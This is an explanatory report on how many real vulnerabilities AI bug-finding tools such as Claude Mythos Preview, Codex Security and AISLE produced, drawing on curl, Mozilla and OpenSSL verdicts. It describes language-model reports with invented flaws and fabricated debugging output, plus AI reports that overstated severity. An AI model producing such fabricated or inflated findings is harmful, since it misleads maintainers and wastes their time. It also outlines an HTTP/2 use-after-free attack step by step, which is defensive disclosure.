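Garrity was right to be suspicious of the true positive rate, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2%. In the same period, Anthropic marked about 1,650 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrew 419 others. The rate counts duplicates as true positives, so it can rise while the number of distinct flaws falls.

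He probably misread the duplicates, though, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, which means the model had found the same bug more than once and the company had counted it each time.

Those duplicates made up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and many had already gone to maintainers. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports. By November it had lowered its count of direct reports to 3,225, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The larger total of 37,966 candidates may contain many more duplicates, since most of those candidates had not reached the ledger.

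Some of the flaws were no longer zero-days when Anthropic reported them, though they may have been unknown when Claude found them. By September, Garrity had identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier look at the ledger, VulnCheck also pointed to an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE, another company using AI to find flaws, had discovered and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

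### What had become public by November

The published part of the ledger includes both serious and minor flaws. One serious flaw let anyone take over administrator accounts on the chat server Rocket.Chat without logging in, and another let an attacker forge certificates accepted by wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The minor flaws include a two-byte memory overflow in wolfSSL and several low-severity bugs in the network analyser Wireshark.

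Counting the identifiers would exaggerate the number of flaws. Anthropic reports 733 identifiers, of which 230 are CVEs and 503 are advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, but one flaw can have both a CVE and an advisory. A few flaws have two CVEs, including one in the FreeBSD operating system.

Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic's own statistics. The research group Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch considers this close to a "smoking gun" for the effect of Mythos Preview.

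The rise is good evidence that companies were finding far more serious flaws than before, but weaker evidence of how many Mythos Preview had found. The timing is consistent with Mythos Preview contributing to the rise, and the organisations' records do not depend on Anthropic's definition of a valid finding. But other AI tools were searching for bugs in the same months, including Google's in Chrome, and the announcement may have pushed companies to look harder.

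### OpenAI's counts

OpenAI has published less about what happens to its findings after the first stage. When it introduced its security agent Aardvark in October 2025, it said that ten of the vulnerabilities the agent had found in open-source projects had received CVEs. In March 2026 it relaunched the agent as Codex Security. It said that in 30 days of testing, the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in outside repositories and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings.

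Those 11,353 findings are comparable to the 6,202 that Anthropic's model rated high or critical, not to the 1,094 that reviewers confirmed. Codex Security tries to reproduce a flaw before reporting it, which should remove some mistakes, but a reproduced bug can still be minor or outside the threat model. OpenAI said that false positives fell by more than half during testing, but this relative improvement does not show how many of the 11,353 were real.

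The totals also cover different kinds of software. Anthropic scanned open-source projects that it considered important, whereas Codex Security scanned its test users' repositories. A critical flaw in one company's internal program may affect nobody outside that company. OpenAI's announcement listed 14 CVEs in open-source software, where outsiders can check the results.

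## What did curl's maintainers find when they judged the reports?

Anthropic's totals pool findings from hundreds of projects. Curl's maintainers judge every report, and lead developer Daniel Stenberg publishes the security team's verdicts on his blog, most recently in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. These verdicts show how AI-assisted reports have fared in a single project since 2024. Other programs include curl as a library, and its roughly 176,000 lines of C code run in phones, cars, televisions and servers.

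For about two years, curl received a lot of worthless AI output, commonly derided as "slop". Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring everything AI helped to produce, as some curl users urge, would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed.

### Invented flaws and the end of the bounty

In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that collects them for software projects. By mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 real vulnerabilities. The money also attracted people who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found. At the start of 2024, Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that these poor reports had not been a big problem until people began using language models to write them.

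The new reports were long and looked professional. Open Source Security (2025) describes one with debugging output for nonexistent functions, along with made-up memory addresses and processor states. A maintainer cannot dismiss such a report at a glance, because a genuine report of a memory-safety bug would contain the same kind of output.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that every reporter would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone who sent slop. He added that the project had not yet received a valid report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025).

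By early July, about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop, and only about 5% had proved to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg also saw more bad reports that he could not clearly attribute to AI, though he often suspected it. Three or four of the security team's seven members spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report, so one invented flaw could waste up to 12 hours of work. Eight reports arrived in a single week, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

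HackerOne lowers a user's reputation for bad reports, but that did not help much because people could open new accounts. Stenberg also considered charging reporters a fee and refunding it if they were right, but he thought this too hostile for an open-source project. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that curl would end its bug bounty on 31 January. Curl briefly took reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

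### Hundreds of bugs, few vulnerabilities

Some people were already using AI much more successfully. In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. It was the first accurate report Stenberg had seen that appeared to rely on AI. A month later the researcher Joshua Rogers reported a real flaw in the code for Kerberos logins to FTP servers, but the code was so broken that nobody could reach the flaw, and curl's developers removed the feature.

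Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, mostly found with ZeroPath's AI code analyser. This surprised Stenberg, because curl already used several conventional analysers as well as fuzzing, and its developers fixed everything those tools reported. The list led to about 50 fixes. The developers rejected some of the other items as false and considered many too minor to change. Rogers and Stanislav Fort of AISLE later sent more lists, and the total soon passed 400.

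Stenberg described most of the problems as small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables, wrong return codes and memory leaks in unusual situations. The examples he published vary a lot in importance:

- A comment said that one of a function's arguments was optional when the code required it. The developers corrected the comment.
- A login routine failed to release memory when a server sent a message of the wrong length. The mistake had been there for more than ten years, and the tool warned that a malicious server could use it to exhaust a program's memory.
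- When downloading over TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, curl accepted packets from any address. The tool pointed out that another machine on the network could insert its own data into the download.

In the eight to ten months up to May 2026, ZeroPath, AISLE and OpenAI's Codex Security prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl. Stenberg estimated that "a dozen or more" of the findings were confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly one for every 20 fixes. Several hundred fixes per release is normal for curl, so he called the tools an evolutionary step.

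The good and bad reports arrived during the same period. In February 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covered a conference talk in which Stenberg described both the low-quality reports and the flaws that only AI tools had found. The difference was in who used the tools and how. Rogers and Fort were security specialists with purpose-built software, while many of the people sending low-quality reports apparently could not tell whether the model was right.

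### Better reports from March 2026

When curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, the invented reports had almost stopped. Stenberg gives these confirmation rates:

| Period | Number of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | less than half the 2025 rate | about 15% |
| January to early July 2025 | about two a week | about 5% |
| March and April 2026 | about double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

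The 2024 percentage is approximate, because Stenberg says only that the 2026 rate matched or slightly exceeded it.

In the months after March, curl received more than one report a day. At that pace, a 15% confirmation rate means about one new vulnerability a week. In the first half of 2025, curl received two reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, or one vulnerability every ten weeks. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg, about half as many as in curl's history through 2024. He thinks a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81.

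Few reports were invented, but many were still wrong or unnecessary. Over most of 2026, about 43% described an ordinary bug, and roughly two in five were confirmed as neither a bug nor a vulnerability. Some of those were probably duplicates of correct reports.

Ending the rewards may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but models had also improved. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same change, which curl's decision cannot explain. Invalid reports still overwhelmed at least one programme that paid. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme in October after a surge of them. Better models probably account for most of the good reports,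 while the lack of a reward helps explain why curl no longer gets many bad ones.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from Mythos

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation, and Stenberg accepted. The access never arrived, so someone who already had it scanned curl for him and sent a report on 6 May 2026. It listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team reached these verdicts:

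| Verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 1 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 |
| False positive | 3 |

The three false positives described limitations that curl's documentation already explained. The report also listed about 20 bugs that the model had classed as ordinary, and almost none of those were false positives. On this evidence, Mythos was good at finding bugs in curl but much less reliable at deciding which ones mattered for security.

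Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more problems than the earlier AI tools, or more advanced ones. He acknowledged that it might be slightly better than those tools and might do better on other software.

The result may also reflect the quality of curl's code. Stenberg acknowledged that the earlier tools had already led to hundreds of fixes and found many of the easier flaws. Before AI tools arrived, curl had also gone through years of fuzzing and several paid audits. The Mythos report called it unlikely that anyone would find a flaw in the most heavily used parts of the code.

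The Mythos scan probably missed dozens of vulnerabilities in curl that other people, nearly all of them using AI, later found. In late May the curl team expected to reach 30 vulnerabilities for the year with its June release, but by November it had confirmed 81. Some of the additional 50 or so may have been in new code, but it is unlikely that most were.

This does not show that Mythos was worse than the tools those people used, because they had months and many of them were searching at once, whereas this was a single scan. The scan also seems to have been less thorough than the searches Anthropic described in April, in which the model ran the software to test suspected flaws. According to the curl report, copies of the model read the files and the main session checked each candidate against the source code, but the report does not mention running curl. The scan is good evidence that one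 pass with Mythos could miss many flaws, but it reveals little about what the model could find with more effort.

### The HTTP/2 flaw

The most serious report of 2026 came four months later, on 15 September, when Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a use-after-free found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning open-source software. Curl's team confirmed it within hours and rated its severity high, a rating it had last given in October 2023.

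The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, affects uploads over HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. Curl keeps a record of each transfer. In simplified form, Stenberg explains the attack as follows:

1. A program uses curl to upload a file to a malicious server.
2. The server makes curl pause the upload, sends part of a response and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
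3. Curl ends the transfer but mistakenly keeps a pointer to its record.
4. The program releases the record and tells curl to shut down.
5. While shutting down, curl sends the server a request that reveals where some of its data is in memory. It then downloads the server's reply into the memory that the record used to occupy.
6. Curl treats part of the reply as the address of a function and runs the attacker's code.

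Without the leak in step 5, memory randomization would force the attacker to guess the right address.

The team stopped short of rating the flaw critical because the attack depends on many conditions. The victim has to upload a file of about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, which needs a valid certificate. Curl also has to reserve memory in a particular order, which varies between Linux distributions and between programs. Even then, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with. Stenberg thinks an attempted attack would most likely crash the program and do nothing more. The team still brought its next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October.

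According to the Mythos report from May, the scan covered HTTP/2, among other areas, and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the flaw was already in the code at that point, the scan missed the most serious one in curl.

### Handling minor flaws in public

Good reports created more work than the low-quality ones had. The team can simply reject a report of an invented flaw, but for a real one it has to write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and publish an advisory. In spring 2026 Stenberg spent nearly all his days on security reports, and his wife became concerned about his working hours. Curl then refused all vulnerability reports for July. No emergency arose, and the project's paying customers did not complain.

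Curl made a more lasting change on October 26, when it began asking reporters to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub. It now keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg hopes volunteers will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Researchers had already begun running AI tools on every fix curl published, looking for similar mistakes nearby. Making fixes public from the start lets them do this before the release.

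Attackers can read the reports too, and they now have longer to use a flaw before a corrected version comes out. Stenberg regards this as unfortunate but acceptable for flaws that "are not terrible". He is not worried that someone will publish a serious flaw by mistake, since reporters almost never understate their findings. The policy still depends on the first assessment being right, because the team cannot make a published flaw secret again if it turns out to be dangerous.

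The team also considered dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities, but the CVE Program's appeals process lets someone else assign an identifier if curl refuses one for a real vulnerability. Instead, the team raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. AI tools often report combinations of curl's many options that no real program is likely to use, or failures so obvious that a programmer would notice them immediately. The team increasingly treats these as ordinary bugs.

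### Forty-five vulnerabilities in one email

A large test of the new standard came almost at once. One of curl's maintainers had enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner at the end of October, and on 5 November 2026 an automated email announced 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which curl had not yet assessed when Stenberg published the team's initial verdicts on the 45:

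| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five confirmed vulnerabilities included the one that was supposedly of medium severity. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five described a vulnerability. That 91% is close to the share of findings that reviewers judged valid in Anthropic's much larger scans, where "valid" could also include a real bug outside a project's threat model. Curl's verdicts show that a set of reports can have a high share of valid findings but few vulnerabilities.

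The 11% should not be applied to those larger totals, though, because Anthropic's analysis had rated nearly all of this batch low, and the scanner's best find in curl, the HTTP/2 flaw, had arrived separately. Curl had also just raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of the 36 ordinary bugs would probably have qualified a year earlier. For the same reason, the 11% is not directly comparable with the 15–16% from the spring.

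Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. They mostly described theoretical problems that no user had run into. He was grateful for the bug reports, but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

The batch still took a lot of work. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to spare his colleagues, who had to read long texts about minor problems. Many reports came with a proposed patch. A few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a developer had to work out the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when he wrote about them.

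### Why curl refuses CVSS scores

Curl labels each vulnerability low, medium, high or critical without calculating a CVSS score. In *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels*, Stenberg (2023) objects that the CVSS formula leaves out how many people use the affected platform or configuration. He also considers it too subjective, since two people who both understand a bug may choose different inputs and get different scores.

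These problems are worse for a library like curl, which has billions of installations serving very different purposes. The CVSS formula tends to give flaws in network software high scores, even if they affect only rare setups. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg argues that no single number can describe the danger in all those environments.

Curl refuses to score its vulnerabilities, but CISA adds scores to them anyway. Stenberg doubts that CISA's analysts can understand every kind of software well enough to score its flaws, given that more than 40,000 CVEs appeared in 2024. His main example is the flaw that curl rated low and CISA scored at 9.1. Such mistakes cause trouble because many companies use scanners that raise an alarm above a certain score, and some have contracts requiring them to respond within a set number of days.

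The curl team discussed submitting a fixed score for each severity level to stop CISA from adding its own. The team decided against this because it would have had to fill in all the formula's inputs, and it considered making up answers close to lying.

Several readers of the post defended CVSS, pointing out that the base score is only a starting point, which each organisation is supposed to adjust for its own systems using a separate set of inputs. On that view, CISA's analysts and companies that skip the adjustment are at fault. Another reader asked how curl's developers could rate a flaw reliably when they don't know how people use their library either.

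Stenberg accepts that curl's team can judge a flaw only from the project's own point of view. But the team knows which features and combinations of options are common, which outside analysts usually don't. A CVSS score shown in a database for a curl vulnerability is therefore an outsider's estimate, and it may conflict with the judgment of the people who know the code best.

### FFmpeg's complaint about Google

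In August 2025 Google's Big Sleep found a memory error in FFmpeg's decoder for a LucasArts animation format used in the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. The report was correct and FFmpeg's maintainers fixed the error, but in late October they publicly called the finding "CVE slop". According to It's FOSS, they asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to search hobbyists' code with AI and then expect volunteers to fix the bugs.

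According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), merely checking whether a file is in the old game's format can trigger the error. An attacker could therefore send a malicious file to a program whose users have never heard of the game, as long as its copy of FFmpeg includes the decoder. The damage looks limited, however. The decoder writes four bytes to memory it has already released, which might corrupt the data used to manage memory.

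Outside ratings of the flaw differ. OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) gives it a CVSS score of 8.7 (high), while Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59734* says the main danger is a crash. Red Hat's entry also expands SANM, the name of the animation format, as "Scaleable Adaptive Network Management", so its writer evidently did not know what the code was for. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* lists several releases that will not get the fix because the changes are too intrusive.

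The argument was mainly about who should do the work. FFmpeg's supporters, as PiunikaWeb (2025) summarises them, said that Google could easily afford to send a patch with each report, and that constant deadlines drive volunteers away. Google's defenders replied that FFmpeg's developers have a duty to fix security flaws because so much other software relies on FFmpeg, and that attackers with similar AI tools would soon find the same flaws. Google gives projects 90 days before it publishes the details, but this deadline did not cause the dispute, since FFmpeg merged its fix on 21 August, two months before the complaint (Lauss, 2025, *avcodec/sanm*).

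Google had explained its policy in July, before the dispute. Within a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which project and product are affected and when the 90 days end, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), of Google Project Zero, wrote that this early notice would help companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they are often slow to pass fixes on to users. That reason is sensible, but it does not address FFmpeg's objection that Google should have supplied a patch. Google has kept the policy, and Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports in November 2026.

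Many of Anthropic's reports to curl included a patch, but curl's developers still had to write most of the fixes themselves. This suggests that patches might have helped FFmpeg less than its maintainers hoped.

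## What did Mozilla and OpenSSL find when they rated the flaws?

Most of the problems in Anthropic's November batch for curl were real, but few were vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, had seen a similar split nine months earlier in a much larger program.

### 112 reports and 22 vulnerabilities

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox because the browser is complex and people have tested it heavily for decades. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first had the model reproduce old, published Firefox vulnerabilities. It reproduced a high percentage, but it might have seen some of them in its training data, so they asked it to find new ones in the current version. They started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the program code in web pages.

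After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it and sent it to Mozilla with a proposed patch. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla asked for all of the findings in bulk, even those that nobody had checked and that might have nothing to do with security. In the end the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and Anthropic submitted 112 reports, which Mozilla sorted as follows:

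| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity vulnerability | 14 | 13% |
| Less severe vulnerability | 8 | 7% |
| Other bug | 90 | 80% |

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* treats all 112 findings as real faults and says its developers had already fixed most of the other 90. The share of true positives was therefore 100% counting all bugs and 20% counting only vulnerabilities. Some of the less serious findings were failed assertions, like the one that stopped SQLite's debug build in Big Sleep's test. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the 90 as crashes and logic errors.

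Mozilla had asked for unfiltered results, so the 20% is not a fair measure of the model's judgement. Each crash was easy to confirm by running its test case, but deciding whether it could harm anyone required people who knew Firefox.

Ben Asher and colleagues also compared the 14 high-severity flaws, found in a two-week search, with all the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025. The 14 equal almost a fifth of that year's total, which implies a total of a little over 70.

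The comparison may overstate the model's share, though. Ben Asher and colleagues do not say whether the 2025 total counts bugs or CVEs, and Mozilla often records many bugs that its own staff found under a single CVE. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs of all severities in a typical month of 2025, or roughly 240 to 360 over the year. If the total counts CVEs, Mozilla probably fixed well over 70 high-severity bugs that year, and 14 would be a smaller fraction of them.

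### What "high" means for a browser

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) sets out the rules for each rating:

| Rating | Rule |
|---|---|
| Critical | Technically the same as high, but the flaw is already public or attackers are known to be using it |
| High | Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw |
| Moderate | Would be high, except that the victim has to take unusual and complex steps |
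| Low | Annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash |

Mozilla's team usually rates a flaw by its symptoms. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an access outside a block of memory, the team assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, and generally does not build an exploit to check. This is a sensible policy for a browser maker because it avoids dismissing a dangerous flaw by mistake and leaves more time for fixing bugs. But a "high" rating from Mozilla is based on the kind of error and how easily a victim could run into it, and does not establish that an attack works.

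Even an exploitable flaw would usually give an attacker only part of what they need. Firefox runs each website in a separate process with few privileges, called a sandbox, and leaves sensitive operations to a privileged parent process. An attacker who exploits a bug in the JavaScript engine controls the sandboxed process for one site. To take over the browser, they normally need a second flaw that lets them escape into the parent process, and they may also have to defeat protections in the operating system, such as memory randomization. Mozilla therefore says that in most cases one high or critical bug is not enough to compromise Firefox. (When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit the flaws it had reported, it succeeded with two, in a test setup without the sandbox.)

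### The 271 flaws in Firefox 150

After fixing the flaws in Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. The system gives each copy of a model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and prove it with a test case. It then removes duplicates and passes the findings to Firefox's engineers. At first Mozilla used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the sandbox. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (Mozilla, 2026) reports that Mozilla staff found dozens more vulnerabilities after Anthropic's initial batch.

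Mozilla then switched to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In April it announced in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Two weeks later it published their ratings:

| Rating | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | 66% |
| Moderate | 80 | 30% |
| Low | 11 | 4% |

Mozilla rated two-thirds of the 271 vulnerabilities as high severity. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had inferred that many of them were probably minor, because the release fixed more than 40 CVEs and only three of those credited Claude.

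There were few CVEs because Mozilla usually groups bugs that its own staff find under shared CVEs. Three of these "rollups" in Firefox 150 cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, 316 in all. The total is more than 271 because the rollups also include bugs that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by reading code or with other models. The three CVEs credited to Claude were for separate bugs that Anthropic had sent Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Counting the CVEs credited to Anthropic, as VulnCheck did in April, therefore misses nearly all of the 271.

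Anthropic pointed out that 271 flaws was over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. The newer model was probably much better, but people also gave more help with the second search. Anthropic's staff ran the first search from outside Mozilla in two weeks. Mozilla ran the second with a system tuned by people who knew the code, and more than 100 people wrote or reviewed the resulting patches. Mozilla has not published how many of the newer model's findings its engineers rejected or classed as ordinary bugs, so its success rate cannot be compared with the earlier 20%.

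Mozilla's figures for all of April show how much of its security work now came from language models:

| How the bug was found | Security bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
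| Total | 423 |

The three figures of 37 are estimates, since Mozilla says only that the 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. The last two sources alone account for about 78 bugs, more than twice as many as Mozilla usually fixed in a month of 2025. Some of the outside reporters may have used AI too. In May, Mozilla was still shipping fixes for flaws from the same search and said it had not yet cleared the backlog.

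#### Twelve public examples

Mozilla normally keeps its bug reports private for several months after a fix, but it published 12 of them early, chosen somewhat arbitrarily. One high-severity bug had been in Firefox's support for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, for 20 years. A call to the function `key()` could trigger a second call, which made the browser rebuild a table and release the old copy's memory while the first call still held a pointer into that memory.

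Another report describes a flaw that matters only in combination with others. A sandboxed process could send the parent process any image as desktop wallpaper, and the parent would decode it. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to take over the sandboxed process and would then need a second flaw in the image decoder, which Mozilla calls hypothetical.

Several of the 12 are sandbox escapes. For these, the model was allowed to change Firefox's source code, provided the changed code ran only inside the sandbox. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over the sandboxed process. Mozilla's bug bounty has similar rules, so these reports met the usual standard, but each demonstrates only the second half of an attack.

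The model's logs also show many failed attempts to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit. Human researchers had escaped that way in earlier years, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the parent process.

#### Could people have found them?

Mozilla wrote in April that every bug it had seen was one an elite human researcher could have found. It had also found no type or complexity of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. Mozilla was working with Anthropic and making the optimistic argument that defenders could now find all the flaws in a program like Firefox. Still, its security team has years of experience with outside researchers' reports, and the first statement makes the model sound less extraordinary.

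That statement is about ability, though, and being able to find a bug doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Skilled people could have found the XSLT bug at any time in 20 years, but either nobody did or nobody told Mozilla. According to Mozilla, finding such bugs by reasoning through source code takes a lot of time from a small number of experts. On this account, the flaws were of familiar kinds, and the ability to look for them everywhere at once was new. The second statement is harder to check, because Mozilla can compare the model's findings only with flaws that people have reported to Mozilla.

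### AISLE's twelve flaws in OpenSSL

OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed flaw, also rates vulnerabilities from low to critical, but gives much more weight than Mozilla does to how likely a program is to be exposed. OpenSSL's *Security Policy* rejects CVSS for much the same reason as curl does. It describes low and moderate flaws as unlikely to be exploitable, limited in their effects, or both. A memory error that would be rated high in Firefox can therefore be rated low in OpenSSL.

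On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, announced the same day that its researchers had identified all of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* confirms this, crediting AISLE staff with every one. It also credits an outside researcher with finding one of the flaws, which AISLE had reported a month before he did. AISLE's staff wrote or helped to write five of the 12 fixes. The credits name people, so they don't show how much of the work AI did.

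OpenSSL rated one flaw high, one moderate and ten low.

The flaw rated high, CVE-2025-15467, is in OpenSSL's code for CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages that secure email uses. An encrypted message carries a short value called an initialization vector, which the recipient needs to decrypt it. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking its length, so an oversized value would overwrite the memory after the buffer. It did this before checking that the message was genuine, so an attacker needed no key. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, says that the overflow could crash the program and might let an attacker run code, depending on the platform's defences.

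Any program that reads CMS messages from strangers was at risk. A web server that uses OpenSSL only to encrypt its connections normally does not read them, so the flaw was much less far-reaching than Heartbleed. CISA still scored it 9.8, or critical, according to heise online's *OpenSSL*. In February OpenSSL amended its advisory after Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that a second type of CMS message also triggered the flaw.

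The moderate flaw was also a stack overflow, in the code that verifies PKCS#12 files, which people use to store private keys. An attacker could choose how far to write past a 64-byte buffer. OpenSSL lowered the rating because programs seldom accept such files from untrusted sources.

Most of the ten low-severity flaws do little more than crash a program or use up its memory. Two are different:

- The `openssl dgst` command, when used with certain signature algorithms, ignored everything after the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. Someone could have altered the rest of a signed file without the same command noticing.
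- A low-level encryption function could leave up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted. OpenSSL's normal interface never calls it in the way that causes this.

The flaws varied in age. Three affect version 1.0.2, which came out in 2015, and four more affect version 1.1.1, from 2018. Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws* reports that some date back to 1998. That is possible, but OpenSSL's advisory doesn't confirm it because it lists only the affected versions. The high-severity flaw was one of the newer ones, affecting no version before 3.0, which came out in 2021.

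So AISLE did find 12 new vulnerabilities in one of the world's most closely examined libraries, as it claimed. One was serious for the programs it affected, but OpenSSL did not consider the other 11 urgent.

### Many finders for the same flaws

AISLE was less dominant in OpenSSL's next three large advisories:

| 2026 advisory | High | Moderate | Low | Credited to AISLE | Reported by more than one party |
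|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| 7 April | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 of 7 | 3 |
| 9 June | 1 | 5 | 12 | 2 of 18 | 6 |
| 25 August | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 of 9 | 4 |

OpenSSL rated all five of AISLE's April flaws low severity. One occurs only on processors with particular instructions and can cause a read of up to 15 bytes too many. Another affects only clients with an uncommon setup, when they connect to servers that also have an uncommon setup. AISLE was the first to report three of the five. For a fourth, OpenSSL (2026) lists six separate reports between February and the end of March, and AISLE's was the last, so the flaw was no longer a zero-day when AISLE reported it.

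After January, more than a third of the flaws had at least two independent finders. OpenSSL rarely records which tools the finders used, but so many people finding the same bugs within weeks of each other suggests that these flaws were fairly easy to find by spring 2026.

The second high-severity flaw came in June. OpenSSL (2026) credits it to Thai Duong of the security company Calif.io, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". When a program checks the signature on a message in an older format called PKCS#7, it passes OpenSSL an object to read the message from. If one list in the message is empty, OpenSSL can release that object even though it belongs to the program, which will probably try to use or release it later. This may crash the program or possibly let an attacker run code. The flaw affects every supported version back to 1.0.2, so it was more than ten years old. Programs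 that use OpenSSL's newer CMS functions instead are not affected.

The June advisory also credits Alex Gaynor of Anthropic with reporting seven flaws, two moderate and five low, though other people had already reported two of them. In one of the moderate flaws, OpenSSL ignored the initialization vector that a program supplied, so every message under the same key used the same vector, which breaks the encryption. This would be very serious in a widely used function, but it affects only programs that combine a rarely used cipher with a function that OpenSSL's documentation advises against.

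Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, attributes two low-severity flaws to the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI. Across the four advisories, OpenSSL rated two of the 46 flaws high, ten moderate and 34 low. AI helped to find both of the high-severity flaws, according to AISLE's own account and OpenSSL's credit to Claude.

Two more releases followed in the autumn. By mid-November, the tracking site stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library* listed 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities for 2026, compared with 18 for 2025. Their average CVSS score on the site was 6.6, near the top of the medium range, so they look more severe there than in OpenSSL's own ratings.

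### Xint's flaw and the one-gigabyte certificate

Xint, a security product from Theori, found one of OpenSSL's April flaws, CVE-2026-31789. Xint grew out of one of the winning systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and it found the flaw under a programme that DARPA set up for finalists after the contest. *Working With DARPA to Secure Open Source Infrastructure* (Leano, 2026) describes the flaw as a heap buffer overflow that could cause a crash or even let an attacker run code.

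OpenSSL's advisory uses nearly the same words for the possible impact, but it rates the flaw low. The bug occurs when a program prints part of a certificate as hexadecimal text, which takes three characters for each byte. OpenSSL multiplied the length by three to work out how much memory to reserve. On a 32-bit system the result wraps around to a small number if it reaches 2³², or about 4.29 billion:

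```
Length of the certificate field     1,431,655,766 bytes
Characters needed (length × 3)      4,294,967,298
Largest number that fits            4,294,967,295
Memory actually reserved                        2 bytes
```

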